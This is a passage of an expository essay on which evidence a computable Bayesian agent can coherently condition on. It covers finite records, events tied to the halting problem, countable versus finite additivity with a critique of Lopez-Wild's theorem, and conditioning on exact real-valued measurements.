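# What information a computable agent can coherently condition on

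## Conditioning, computability and the three forms evidence takes

Bayesian epistemology uses probability theory to study rational belief. It represents an agent's opinions as numbers between 0 and 1, called credences, and examines how these should fit together at any one time and how they should change when the agent learns something. The standard rule for changing them is conditioning. When the agent learns E, its new credence in each hypothesis H should equal its old credence in H given E.

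The theory places few restrictions on what E may be. An ideal Bayesian assigns probabilities to a collection of propositions, called its algebra of events, and may condition on any of them. If the agent watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones, its algebra includes "the third bit is a one", "every bit is a one" and "the proportion of ones settles down to one half". A computer program watching the same sequence has read only finitely many bits at any moment, and no finite number of bits establishes either of the last two propositions. So the theory lets an agent learn things that a program apparently could not.

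Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that computable probability theory is a fitting framework for modelling more realistic reasoners. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, adds a normative reason, that if "ought" implies "can", a rule of belief that no program could follow does not bind people or machines. Computability ignores limits on running time and memory, so an impossibility result holds for every machine, however large, but a positive result may be of no practical use.

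### The ratio formula and a worked case

When E has positive probability, the probability of H given E is a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the update on evidence E into steps. The credence in every possibility incompatible with E drops to zero, and the remaining credences grow by a common factor until they sum to 1. An agent that thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another therefore still thinks so afterwards. If P(E) is zero, E is called a null event, and the new credences are undefined because the formula divides by zero.

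Suppose an agent assigns prior probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit in a sequence is a one, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that a fair coin produces the bits. The agent then sees three ones. Three ones have probability 1 under the all-ones hypothesis and 1/8 under the coin hypothesis, so their prior probability was 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. The all-ones hypothesis contributes 1/2 to this sum, so its posterior probability is (1/2)/(9/16) = 8/9. The probability that the next bit is a one is therefore 8/9 + (1/9)(1/2) = 17/18.

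After n ones in a row, the all-ones hypothesis has probability 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1024/1025 after ten ones. The probability never reaches 1, but a single zero would reduce it to 0 permanently. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, gives the general result that if a prior assigns positive probability to a particular sequence, and the agent observes that sequence, then the agent's probabilities for the correct next bit tend to 1.

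The posterior probability of the all-ones hypothesis reaches exactly 1 only after conditioning on the whole infinite sequence. A fair coin lands heads forever with probability zero, so the event "every bit is a one" has prior probability 1/2, all of it from the all-ones hypothesis, and the posterior is (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. This conditional probability is well defined because the event has positive probability, but a program never reaches a point at which it has learned that the event occurred.

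In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando distinguishes finite-horizon events, which a finite amount of evidence can settle, from infinite-horizon events, which only an infinite amount can settle. After three binary observations, an agent has one of eight possible records, and the events it can have settled are the 256 collections of those records. The full algebra of events is uncountable. In finitary updating, the agent conditions at each step on a finite amount of data, such as three ones. In infinitary updating, it conditions in one step on something that no finite record settles, such as the entire sequence.

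### Why coherence seems to require conditioning

An agent is coherent if its credences obey the probability axioms at each time and it updates by conditioning. The best-known arguments for coherence concern bets. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay up to its credence times the payout for a bet. It pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. The agent has spent $105 and collects $100 whether or not the proposition is true, so it loses $5 either way. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss.

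The corresponding argument for conditioning, due to David Lewis and Paul Teller, uses bets at two times. Suppose the agent in the coin example plans to set its probability for the all-ones hypothesis to 2/3 after seeing three ones, where conditioning would set it to 8/9. Before the first bit appears, a bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent a bet that pays $72 if the hypothesis is true, and promises to refund the price if the first three bits are not all ones. The agent's fair price for this bet is 8/9 of $72, or $64. The bookmaker also sells it a bet that pays $16 if the first three bits are all ones, at the fair price of $9.

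If any of the three bits is zero, the agent gets its $64 back and has lost $9. If all three are ones, the agent wins $16 on the small bet, but it now values the large one at 2/3 of $72. It sells that bet back to the bookmaker for $48, having paid $64. Its total is 16 − 9 − 16, again a loss of $9. If the agent had planned to move to 8/9, the bookmaker would have made nothing on the resale.

The parties have to notice when the evidence has come in, but they don't have to find out whether the all-ones hypothesis is true, because the bookmaker buys the bet back first. If the evidence were "every bit is a one" instead of "the first three bits are ones", the time to buy it back would never come. The argument in this form therefore applies much more directly to finitary updating than to infinitary updating.

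The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two worries about arguments from betting. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may reasonably refuse a bet on something she firmly believes, and a guaranteed loss of money seems to be a practical defect, when the argument was meant to show an epistemic one. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead. They argue that if an agent's credences break the probability axioms, she could have had other credences that would be closer to the truth however the world turns out. Defenders of this approach have extended it to conditioning.

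### Programs and the halting problem

The usual mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a processing unit with finitely many internal states, and a finite list of commands that specify what the unit writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A machine may reach a halting state or run forever. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which can simulate any other machine from its code number.

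A set of whole numbers is computable if some program, given any number, always finishes and correctly outputs whether the number is in the set. The standard example of a noncomputable set comes from the halting problem. If we number all programs, we can let K be the set of numbers k such that program k eventually stops when given k as input. If a program could decide membership in K, we could use it to write another program that, given k, runs forever if program k stops on input k and stops otherwise. Given its own number as input, this new program would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so no program can decide membership in K.

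A program can nevertheless list K. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, and prints k whenever program k stops on input k. Every member of K eventually appears. A set that a program can list is called recursively enumerable, or r.e. However long the program runs, its list can't show that a missing number will never appear. If a second program could list the numbers outside K, one could decide whether a given number is in K by running both programs until the number appeared on one of the lists. A set is computable exactly when both it and its complement are r.e. (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010, *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*).

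A program can also compute K in a still weaker sense, by revising its guesses. It guesses that program k will not stop, and changes the guess if program k does stop. The guess changes at most once and ends up right. A set or quantity is limit-computable if some program's guesses converge to the right answer, with no known bound on how long this takes. If program k is still running after a billion steps, we generally can't tell whether the current guess is final.

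Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, think a probability of this sort is nearly worthless to a finite reasoner. The reasoner has no guarantee at any finite stage that the current estimate is close, and can't even tell whether it is too high or too low. The three compare it with large-sample statistics, which also relies on limits but has rates of convergence that a scientist can check. A finite reasoner knows more about a quantity that a program approximates from below. One example is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over every k in K. The running total rises each time another program stops, and the true sum is always at least that total.

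A real number is computable if a program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. The digits of π never end, but a program that has printed 3.1415 shows that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416. Computability extends in the same way to priors, which are probability measures on infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Such a measure assigns 1 to the empty record, and each record's probability is the sum of the probabilities of that record followed by a zero and that record followed by a one. These values on finite records determine the probability of every event in the full algebra. The measure is computable if a program, given any finite record and any n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the record's probability.

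The coin prior is one of the simplest such measures. It gives a record of n ones the probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and every other record of length n the probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

### Machines that read an infinite tape

To ask whether a program could respond to an entire infinite sequence, we need a machine that accepts such a sequence as input. The machine Lopez-Wild describes has an input tape that extends infinitely to the right, some working tapes, and an output tape on which it writes from left to right. It may run forever as long as it keeps extending its output, but it may not erase what it has written. If it could erase, nobody could learn anything from the output at any finite time, because the machine might later replace it.

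Under these rules, the machine has taken only finitely many steps when it writes a symbol, so it has read only a finite beginning of the input. It would write the same symbol for any other input with the same beginning. Klaus Weihrauch, whose textbook on computable analysis is the standard reference, calls this the Finiteness Property. It implies that every computable function between infinite sequences is continuous, which means that inputs that agree for long enough produce outputs that agree for as long as one likes.

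No machine can read an infinite string of bits and write "yes" if they are all ones and "no" otherwise. If it writes "yes" on the all-ones input, it does so after reading finitely many ones, say a thousand, so it also writes "yes" on an input that has a zero after the first thousand ones. If it never writes "yes", it fails on the all-ones input. Faster hardware or more memory would not help. A machine can, however, copy its input with every bit flipped, because each output bit needs only one input bit.

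The converse of the rule is false, because some continuous functions are not computable. A function that ignores its input and always outputs the same infinite sequence is continuous, but if that sequence lists the membership of K bit by bit, no program computes it. When a result in this field establishes only that a function is continuous, there may still be no program for it, although a proof of discontinuity does rule one out.

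Lopez-Wild uses the Finiteness Property to conclude that a coherent computable agent has to be countably additive, meaning that its probabilities add up over a countable infinity of exclusive events as well as over finitely many. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesianism, thought an agent should be free to imagine a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, with probability 0 for each number and 1 for the whole set. These credences are only finitely additive. A program computing them from a description of a set might read that the set contains 1, then 2, then 3, and at some point it would have to give the probability to within a half. An answer of 1 is wrong if the description goes on to rule out every further number, and an answer of 0 is wrong if the set is all the natural numbers. The proof concerns programs that take a description of an entire infinite set as input, which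 is much more demanding than handling finite records.

### Three things that go by the name of uncomputable evidence

Evidence may be uncomputable because it is an event that is hard to decide, where the agent learns a single proposition about the whole sequence. Logicians rank such propositions by the number of alternations of "there is" and "for all" needed to define them in terms of finite records. "There is a zero somewhere" needs one "there is", and if it is true, some finite record proves it. "Every bit is a one" needs one "for all", so a finite record can refute it but none can prove it. The strong law of large numbers for a fair coin, in Zaffora Blando's formulation, needs three: for every margin of error there is a stage after which, at all later stages, the proportion of zeros is within that margin of one half. No finite record can prove or refute it. The difficulty lies in verifying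 these propositions, since all of them have short definitions and the all-ones sequence is about the easiest sequence to generate.

A computable agent can condition on a data stream that no program generates, because it receives the bits from outside and doesn't have to generate them. For example, let the k-th bit be a one if k belongs to K and a zero if it does not. No program prints this stream, because such a program would decide the halting problem. A fair coin also produces an uncomputable stream with probability 1, since there are only countably many programs, and hence countably many computable streams, and the coin produces each of these with probability zero. In both cases, the agent holds only a finite string at any time, and some trivial program prints that string.

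The evidence may also be a set of sentences that no program can list. The usual example is a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such an extension includes all of PA's theorems, contains either each arithmetical sentence or its negation, and never contradicts itself. No program can list it because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent extension of PA that a program can list leaves some sentence undecided. PA's theorems on their own are not computable either, but they are r.e., since a program can list them by generating proofs. An agent can therefore receive them one at a time as they are proved.

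Mercier and colleagues describe a complete extension that is at least limit-computable. To build it, one goes through all the sentences in order and adds each one unless the collection so far refutes it. Deciding whether the collection refutes a sentence is the same kind of problem as deciding whether a program halts, so a program can output "no" at first and switch to "yes" if it finds a refutation.

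Any set of sentences can be encoded as a stream whose k-th bit records whether the k-th sentence belongs to the set. An agent reading that stream sees the zeros as well as the ones, in a fixed order. A program that lists theorems outputs only members of the set, in whatever order it finds the proofs, and a sentence that has not appeared may appear later or never. Sentences also entail one another, and coherent credences must respect those entailments even if nobody has noticed them.

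In all these cases the difficulty comes from what the agent learns, but an uncomputable prior can cause difficulty even when the evidence is as elementary as possible. The best-known example is Solomonoff's universal prior, an idealized starting point for all prediction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places versions of this prior in the same hierarchy of definability used to rank events.

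Mercier and colleagues prove that logic alone can force a prior to be uncomputable. Their result covers any assignment of probabilities to arithmetical sentences that gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and is additive over sentences that PA proves incompatible. If such an assignment were computable, a program could use it to build a complete, consistent extension of PA, which is impossible. The program would go through the sentences in order, keeping either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first confirmed to have positive probability together with those already kept. At least one of the two must have positive probability, and a program can confirm that a computable number is positive when it is. No program can therefore compute the credences of an agent with such a prior, even before any evidence arrives. If those credences are limit-computable, so are the ratios between them,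 again without any error bound.

A prior that singles out an uncomputable stream can itself be uncomputable. If we replace the all-ones hypothesis in the coin example with the hypothesis that the data will be the halting stream, which records membership in K, then at every point the stream's bits so far followed by the correct next bit have prior probability above one half, while the same bits followed by the wrong one have at most a quarter. A program that computed the prior could therefore compute the halting stream bit by bit, which is impossible, so no program can compute the prior.

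### Conditioning on finite records

If a computable prior gives every finite record positive probability, an agent can compute conditional probabilities given any finite record. Let s be the record so far and t any possible continuation. The conditional probability of t given s is a/b, where a is the prior probability of s followed by t, and b is the prior probability of s. A program can approximate both numbers to any accuracy. Since b is positive, the program eventually finds a positive fraction c that is certainly below b. It then approximates a and b to within an error d, using an approximation to b that is at least c. Because a is at most b, the resulting ratio is wrong by at most 2d/c. To get the conditional probability to within any error e, the program sets d to ce/2.

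The updated probabilities form a computable measure on the bits still to come, which again gives every finite record positive probability, so the agent can keep updating forever. Conditioning on s and then on t gives the same result as conditioning on both together. The argument holds for any source of bits, including a program, a coin or the halting stream.

The requirement of positive probability matters because a program cannot always tell whether a computable number is zero. For each program k, consider the number that equals 2⁻ᵐ if program k stops after exactly m steps on input k, and 0 if it never stops. This number is computable, since running the program for n steps gives it to within 2⁻ⁿ, but deciding for every k whether it is zero would solve the halting problem. If a prior assigns probabilities like these, a program that tries to divide by one of them may search forever for a positive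 lower bound. Belot reserves the word "prior" for measures that give every finite record positive probability, and Zaffora Blando calls such measures open-minded, because they rule out no finite string of observations in advance. The argument does not cover exact real-valued measurements, since each exact value may have probability zero.

The argument also does not show that conditioning is fast. Ackerman and colleagues point out that conditional probabilities on finite sets are clearly computable but may still be very hard to obtain. In their example, the agent learns only the output of a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert) applied to a random string of n bits. A program can find the exact conditional distribution of the string by trying all 2ⁿ possibilities, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can even draw a sample from that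 distribution.

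## Conditioning on an event that no finite record settles

An agent can learn that something happened without seeing the record that proves it. Suppose a colleague watches repeated coin tosses and tells the agent only that heads has come up at least once. The colleague has seen a finite record, but the agent has not, so the agent's new evidence is an event about the whole infinite sequence of tosses. If the event has positive prior probability, the ratio formula gives a posterior. Whether a program can compute that posterior depends largely on how a program could recognize the event.

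### Ranking events by how a program can recognize them

The table assumes a computable prior and an event with positive probability under that prior. It lists the worst case at each rank, and particular events are often easier to condition on.

| What a program can do | Example | Probability of the event | Posterior given the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle it from a finite record | The third toss is heads | Computable | Computable |
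| Confirm it but not refute it | Heads comes up at some point | Limit-computable, from below | Limit-computable |
| Refute it but not confirm it | Every toss is heads | Limit-computable, from above | Limit-computable |
| Neither | Heads comes up infinitely often | May not be limit-computable | May not be limit-computable |

An event in the first row amounts to a finite collection of records, so the argument for finite records covers it. If a program decides for every sequence whether the event occurs, some fixed number of tosses is enough for all of them. Otherwise some records of every length would leave the program undecided, and we could extend such records one toss at a time to build an infinite sequence on which it never decided.

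The events in the second row are r.e. open, which means that a program can list finite records such that the event happens exactly when the sequence begins with one of them. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) define a similar notion, calling a proposition verifiable if some method that never errs comes to believe it exactly when it is true. They prove that the verifiable propositions are the open ones, meaning that every sequence that makes the proposition true has a finite beginning that guarantees it. Their methods need not be computable, so an event can be open even though no program lists the records that confirm it.

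A program approximates the probability of an r.e. open event by adding up the probabilities of the records listed so far, counting any overlap once. The total rises toward the true value, which Ackerman and colleagues note is not computable in general. The program approximates the posterior of a hypothesis about finitely many tosses by dividing the total for the hypothesis and the event together by the total for the event. This ratio converges, but it can move both up and down. Refutable events are the complements of confirmable ones, so a program approximates their probabilities from above.

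Heads comes up infinitely often if, for every k, there are at least k heads. As k grows, the probability of at least k heads falls toward the probability of infinitely many. For an arbitrary event of this form, a program can only approximate each of the corresponding probabilities from below, so the calculation has one limit inside another. *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) proves that a program with access to answers to the halting problem could approximate the probability of such an event from one side. Each further alternation of "there is" and "for all" in an event's definition requires a more powerful source of answers. The paper also gives an event whose probability is not limit-computable, namely that a universal machine consulting an endless series of fair coin tosses produces an output for every input.

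An event of high rank can still be easy to condition on. The strong law of large numbers takes three alternating quantifiers to state ("for all", "there is", "for all"), but a fair coin obeys it with probability 1, so conditioning on it changes no credence.

### An event that encodes the halting problem

Even for a fair coin, conditioning on a confirmable event can produce a posterior that no program computes. Let A be the event that the first head comes after exactly n tails, where program n halts on input n. If A happens, a program can confirm it by counting the n tails and then running program n on input n until it halts.

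The first head comes after exactly n tails with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. P(A) is the sum of these probabilities over every n for which program n halts, and it is positive because some programs halt. If program n runs forever, "exactly n tails first" is incompatible with A, so its posterior probability given A is zero. If program n halts, "exactly n tails first" entails A, so its posterior probability is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾/P(A), which is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ because P(A) is at most 1.

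A program that computed these posteriors could decide the halting problem. Given n, it would compute the posterior to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺³⁾ and output "halts" if the result was above 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾. Since no program can decide the halting problem, the posterior given A is not computable.

This problem arises for an agent that learns only that A happened, perhaps from a colleague who saw the tosses and ran the right program. An agent that watched the tosses itself would avoid the problem, because after seven tails and a head its credence in "exactly seven tails first" would be 1, whether or not program 7 halts.

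This agent can condition on the part of A that it has verified so far. Let Aₛ be the event that the first head comes after exactly n tails, for some n up to s such that program n halts within s steps. The first s + 1 tosses settle Aₛ, and a program can work out which values of n qualify. Once at least one value qualifies, the program can compute the posteriors given Aₛ exactly, as fractions.

Suppose only programs 1 and 4 have halted by stage s. Then Aₛ has probability 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32, and the agent's credence is 8/9 that one tail came first and 1/9 that four did. If program 0 now halts, the probability rises by 1/2 to 25/32. The agent's credence that no tails came first jumps from 0 to 16/25, and its credence in one tail drops from 8/9 to 8/25.

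As s grows, these posteriors converge to the posteriors given A. At stage s, the largest error in the agent's credence about any event is (P(A) − P(Aₛ))/P(A), the share of A's probability that the agent has not yet verified. No program can compute a bound on this error that shrinks to zero, because such a bound would make the posterior computable.

Conditioning on a refutable event can also produce a posterior that the agent can't compute. If the agent learns that A did not happen, its posterior for "exactly n tails first" is zero if program n halts and at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ if program n runs forever, so computing this posterior for every n would solve the halting problem.

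If we replace "program n halts" with "program n halts on every input", the posterior is not even limit-computable. If a program could produce guesses that converged to the posterior, we could use them to produce guesses that converged to the right answer about which programs halt on every input. No program can do this. If one could, we could write a program e that, on input x, waits for a stage after x at which the guess is that e does not halt on every input, and then halts. If the guesses settled on "it does", e would halt on only finitely many inputs, and if they settled on "it does not", e would halt on every input, so the guesses would be wrong either way. The new event is still open, since n tails followed by a head guarantee it whenever program n halts on every input, but no program can list those values of n.

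### Almost decidable events

The posterior is easy to compute if the condition is that n, the number of tails before the first head, is even. For a fair coin, this event has probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3, counting zero as even. Given the event, the probability that the first toss was heads is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. No fixed number of tosses always settles the event, because the sequence may begin with any number of tails. But the first head settles it, so only the all-tails sequence leaves it unsettled, and that sequence has probability zero.

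Events like this are almost decidable. In the definition that Ackerman and colleagues use, an event is almost decidable under a given prior if there are two r.e. open events, one inside it and one inside its complement, whose probabilities sum to 1. A program can then decide whether the event occurred, except on a set of probability zero where it never halts. Ackerman and colleagues give a result due to Galatolo and others that the posterior given an almost decidable event is computable if the event has positive probability. One program works for all such events, as long as it receives a list of the records that confirm the event and a list of those that refute it.

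Adding up the probabilities of the confirming records approximates the event's probability from below, and subtracting the total for the refuting records from 1 approximates it from above. The two approximations converge to the same value, so a program can stop when they are close enough. For any finite record s, the event "s, and the original event" is also almost decidable, so a program can compute its probability in the same way. The posterior of s is this probability divided by that of the original event, which is positive, whereas an exact measurement can have probability zero.

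The exception for null events is often unavoidable. If k fair tosses always settle an event, its probability is a whole number divided by 2ᵏ, so it cannot be 1/3 or 2/3. Ackerman and colleagues describe Mann's construction of an event with any given computable probability. We read the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and ask whether that number is below the target probability. A program can answer once the digits differ from the target's, which happens with probability 1.

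Genin and Kelly use a looser notion, calling an event almost surely decidable if its boundary has probability zero. The boundary consists of the sequences for which no finite beginning settles the event. The halting event A is almost surely decidable, because only the all-tails sequence lies on its boundary. It is still not almost decidable, because no program can list the values of n for which program n runs forever.

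Almost decidability is sufficient but not necessary for a computable posterior. Under a prior that gives probability 1/2 to the all-ones sequence and 1/2 to fair coin flips, the event "every bit is a one" has probability 1/2, but no finite record can confirm it, so it is not almost decidable. The posterior given this event is still trivial to compute, because every further bit is certain to be a one.

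If a confirmable event E has positive probability, the posterior given E is computable if and only if P(E) is. When P(E) is computable, a program can compute how much of E's probability it has yet to verify, which bounds the error of the stage-by-stage posteriors. Conversely, suppose the posterior is computable. Some finite record s has positive probability and guarantees E, so P(s | E) = P(s)/P(E), and a program can compute P(E) by dividing P(s) by P(s | E).

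### Infinite disjunctions and countable additivity

The halting event A is a disjunction of infinitely many events, one for each program that halts. The posteriors given Aₛ converge to the posterior given A only if the probabilities of these events add up to the probability of A. Finite additivity guarantees this only for finitely many exclusive events, while countable additivity also guarantees it for infinite sequences of them. Equivalently, countable additivity requires P(Eₙ) to converge to P(E) when each of the events E₁, E₂, ... includes the one before and E is their union.

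Countable additivity guarantees that the probabilities of countably many disjoint events sum to the probability of their union, but it gives no rate of convergence. *Proof mining and probability theory* (2024) gives an example in which the outcome is either a natural number or one extra point. The probability of each number is computable, but the partial sums of these probabilities converge with no computable rate, and the probability that the outcome is a natural number is not computable.

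Kolmogorov's 1933 treatise, the source of standard probability theory, introduces countable additivity through a separate final axiom. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, recalls that Kolmogorov derived the earlier axioms informally from observed frequencies but thought it "almost impossible to elucidate" the empirical meaning of the final one.

Countable additivity adds no constraint on credences about finite records. Howard (2006), in *Countable Additivity and the Foundations of Bayesian Statistics*, represents an observer's possibilities as a tree with finitely many branches at each node, and shows that any finitely additive measure on the events of this tree is countably additive. For sequences of tosses, if an event that finite records always settle is divided into infinitely many mutually exclusive events of the same kind, all but finitely many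 of them are impossible, so countable additivity follows from finite additivity.

Countable additivity matters for events that no finite record settles. Vovk constructs a finitely additive measure on infinite sequences of zeros and ones under which a one has probability 0 of appearing at any given position but probability 1 of appearing somewhere. An agent who is certain that each individual bit is zero agrees with this measure on every event that finitely many bits settle. If the agent's credences are countably additive, it must give probability 0 to a one appearing somewhere.

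Two agents can have identical, easily computed credences about every finite record, yet one can assign probability 0 to a confirmable event while the other assigns it probability 1. A program can approximate the probability of a confirmable event from below only because the measure is countably additive. Vovk's measure requires the axiom of choice or something similarly nonconstructive, so we can prove that it exists but can't fully specify it.

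Under Vovk's measure, the position of the first 1 is the outcome of a de Finetti lottery. Each ticket must have probability 0, because giving every ticket the same positive probability would make the total infinite. The lottery therefore violates countable additivity, which would require the ticket probabilities to sum to 1.

*Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) describes two concerns of people who, like de Finetti, resist the axiom of countable additivity. One is that in some settings finitely additive probabilities exist and countably additive ones do not. The other is that the arguments for the axiom may prove too much, because they seem to apply to unions of any infinite size. If they do, every union of events with probability zero would also have probability zero. That would rule out a fair coin tossed forever,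 since each infinite sequence has probability zero and one of them must occur.

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, argues that a betting argument for countable additivity can be made precise. According to Lopez-Wild, the standard objection to such arguments overlooks the differences between several notions of convergence for random quantities.

### Lopez-Wild's theorem on finite additivity

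Lopez-Wild's other argument, from computability, depends on the theorem that no merely finitely additive measure on a countably generated algebra is computable. A measure is merely finitely additive if it is finitely but not countably additive, and an algebra of events is countably generated if all its events can be built from a countable list of them.

The proof begins with Lopez-Wild's coding of events, in which a program's input tape lists facts of the form "the event properly includes B" and "B properly includes the event", where B comes from a countable list. The program must output an approximate probability after reading finitely many of these facts. By the Finiteness Property, a computable measure is therefore continuous, which means that events that share enough of these facts receive nearly equal probabilities.

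Lopez-Wild argues that if events E₁, E₂, ... grow to a union E, they also converge to E in the topology that these facts define, so any fact on the list that is true of E is eventually true of the Eₙ. Continuity then makes P(Eₙ) converge to P(E), which is countable additivity. If a measure is only finitely additive, this convergence fails for at least one growing sequence, so it is not continuous and no program computes it.

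### How the theorem depends on the coding of sets

Even for countably additive measures, how accurately a program can compute a set's measure depends on how the set is described to it. In *Representations of measurable sets in computable measure theory* (2014), one kind of description lets a program approximate the measure only from below. If the description also gives the same kind of information about the complement, and the total measure is finite and computable, a program can compute the set's measure to any accuracy.

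One step in Lopez-Wild's proof, from "the Eₙ grow to E" to "the Eₙ converge to E", depends on how sets are coded. The step is sound if a set of natural numbers is coded as an infinite string of bits, each recording whether a particular number belongs to the set, because the Eₙ eventually agree with E on any finite set of bits. So no program can compute a de Finetti lottery from such strings.

The step fails for the coding that Lopez-Wild applies to the lottery, where B may be any finite or cofinite set. A cofinite set leaves out only finitely many numbers. Let Eₙ be the set of numbers from 1 to n, so that E is the set of all natural numbers. E properly includes the set of all numbers except 1, but no Eₙ does, because each Eₙ is finite. The Eₙ therefore do not converge to E under this coding.

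The theorem as Lopez-Wild states it also has a counterexample. The algebra of finite and cofinite sets is countably generated, because it has only countably many members. The measure that gives every finite set probability 0 and every cofinite set probability 1 is finitely additive, because no two cofinite sets are disjoint. It is not countably additive, because each single number has probability 0 but the set of all the numbers has probability 1.

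A program can read Lopez-Wild's code for one of these sets until it finds either that the set is a subset of a finite set or that it has a cofinite subset. It always finds one of the two, and it outputs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If each set is instead given as a finite list with a flag that marks the list as the members or the exceptions, the program only has to read the flag.

An agent with these credences can also condition. If it learns that none of the first thousand tickets won, it conditions on a cofinite set, which has probability 1, so its credences stay the same. Richer examples use sets that eventually follow a repeating pattern, such as the even numbers. Each of these sets has a finite description, and we can set its probability to the proportion of numbers in the repeating pattern that belong to it. An even ticket then wins with probability 1/2, a multiple of ten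 with probability 1/10, and any particular ticket with probability 0. Given that the winning number is even, the probability that it is a multiple of ten is 1/5. A program can do all of these calculations, and the measure is still only finitely additive.

Lopez-Wild's conclusion that a bounded agent's credences must be countably additive therefore does not hold for agents whose events all have finite descriptions. It does hold for a de Finetti lottery on every set of natural numbers, even when the code includes finite and cofinite sets. At any stage, the facts a program has read about the even numbers also fit some finite set, which has probability 0, and some cofinite set, which has probability 1, so any approximation it outputs is off by at least a half for one of these two sets.

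## Conditioning on an exact real-valued measurement

Textbook Bayesian statistics lets an agent learn the exact value of a continuous quantity, such as a length, a temperature or an arrival time. A measurement would need infinitely many digits to establish even a short statement like "X = 0.5". Suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its binary digits then behave like tosses of a fair coin. The first ten digits confine X to an interval with probability 1/1024, and the agent can condition on that interval with the ratio formula. Each further digit halves the probability, so the exact value has probability zero.

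An exact reading is infinite evidence and has probability zero, so the ratio formula for conditional probability doesn't apply. The agent can't dismiss such evidence as too improbable to arise, because some exact value is certain to occur.

### Conditional probability without a ratio

An obvious repair is to condition on a small region around the evidence and let the region shrink, but the answer can depend on how it shrinks. Suppose an agent learns that X = Y for a point (X, Y) chosen at random in the unit square. If it learns this as "X − Y is 0", the natural approximation is a band of constant width around the diagonal, and in the limit X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it learns this as "X/Y is 1", the natural approximation is a wedge that widens away from the corner at the origin, which favours larger values of X. The probability that X exceeds 1/2 is 1/2 with the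 band and 3/4 with the wedge.

This is an instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Saad (2026) says in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* that there is no canonical way to condition on an event like X = Y, and notes that Kolmogorov called conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible".

Kolmogorov's own definition treats all the possible readings of X together. A conditional probability of an event B is any function f such that, for every set A of readings,

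P(B and X in A) = ∫_A f(x) P_X(dx)

Here P_X is the distribution of X, and the integral adds up f over the readings in A, weighted by their probability. If X has only finitely many possible values, f(x) is the familiar ratio. If X is continuous, the equation still holds when we change f at a single reading or on any other set of readings with total probability zero. The definition therefore determines f only up to a null set and allows any value for f(0.5).

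Requiring continuity often makes the answer unique. If two functions satisfy the definition and are both continuous at x, they agree at x, provided that every interval around x has positive probability. *On Computability and Disintegration* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2015) uses a condition due to Tjur under which conditioning on sets that shrink toward a reading gives the same answer for every reasonable choice of sets. Under mild assumptions, the condition holds at every reading exactly when a continuous conditional distribution exists. In the unit square, X − Y and X/Y are different measurements, each with a continuous answer, so an agent that knows which one it measured faces no paradox.

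A joint distribution of X and Y is computable if a program can sample the pair to any accuracy, using fair coin tosses as its only source of randomness. Ackerman and colleagues ask whether a program can then compute the distribution of Y given X = x, reading as many digits of x as it needs. Conditional probabilities are arbitrary on any set of readings that has probability zero, so they let the program fail on such a set.

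### A coin that chooses a rational or a random real

In their simplest negative example, a fair coin toss determines how X is generated. If the coin lands heads, X is drawn from a fixed list of all the rationals between 0 and 1, with probability 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, and so on. If it lands tails, X is uniform between 0 and 1. Overall, X equals the first rational on the list with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/8. A program can easily sample from this distribution.

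Suppose the agent learns the exact value x of X and wants the probability that the coin landed heads. If x is rational, this probability is 1, because the list gives every rational a positive probability and a uniform draw is rational with probability zero. If x is irrational, it is 0, except perhaps on a null set of irrationals.

Every interval contains both rationals and irrationals, so this conditional probability is discontinuous everywhere, and no program can compute it. Ignoring a null set of readings doesn't make it computable, because the remaining readings still include every rational and almost every irrational.

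A program can do well if we let it err with a small probability. It can check whether x is within a small margin of one of the first ten rationals on the list, and answer "heads" if so and "tails" otherwise. This fails if X is a later rational, which has probability 1/2048, or if a uniform draw lands within the margin of one of the ten. A longer list reduces the first probability, and narrowing the margin makes the second as small as we like. Ackerman and colleagues prove that such approximations converge to the true conditional probability on average over readings, with a computable bound on the average error. They also report that a similar discontinuity explains an older result by Osherson, Stob and Weinstein on computable Bayesian learners.

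### No single procedure conditions every distribution

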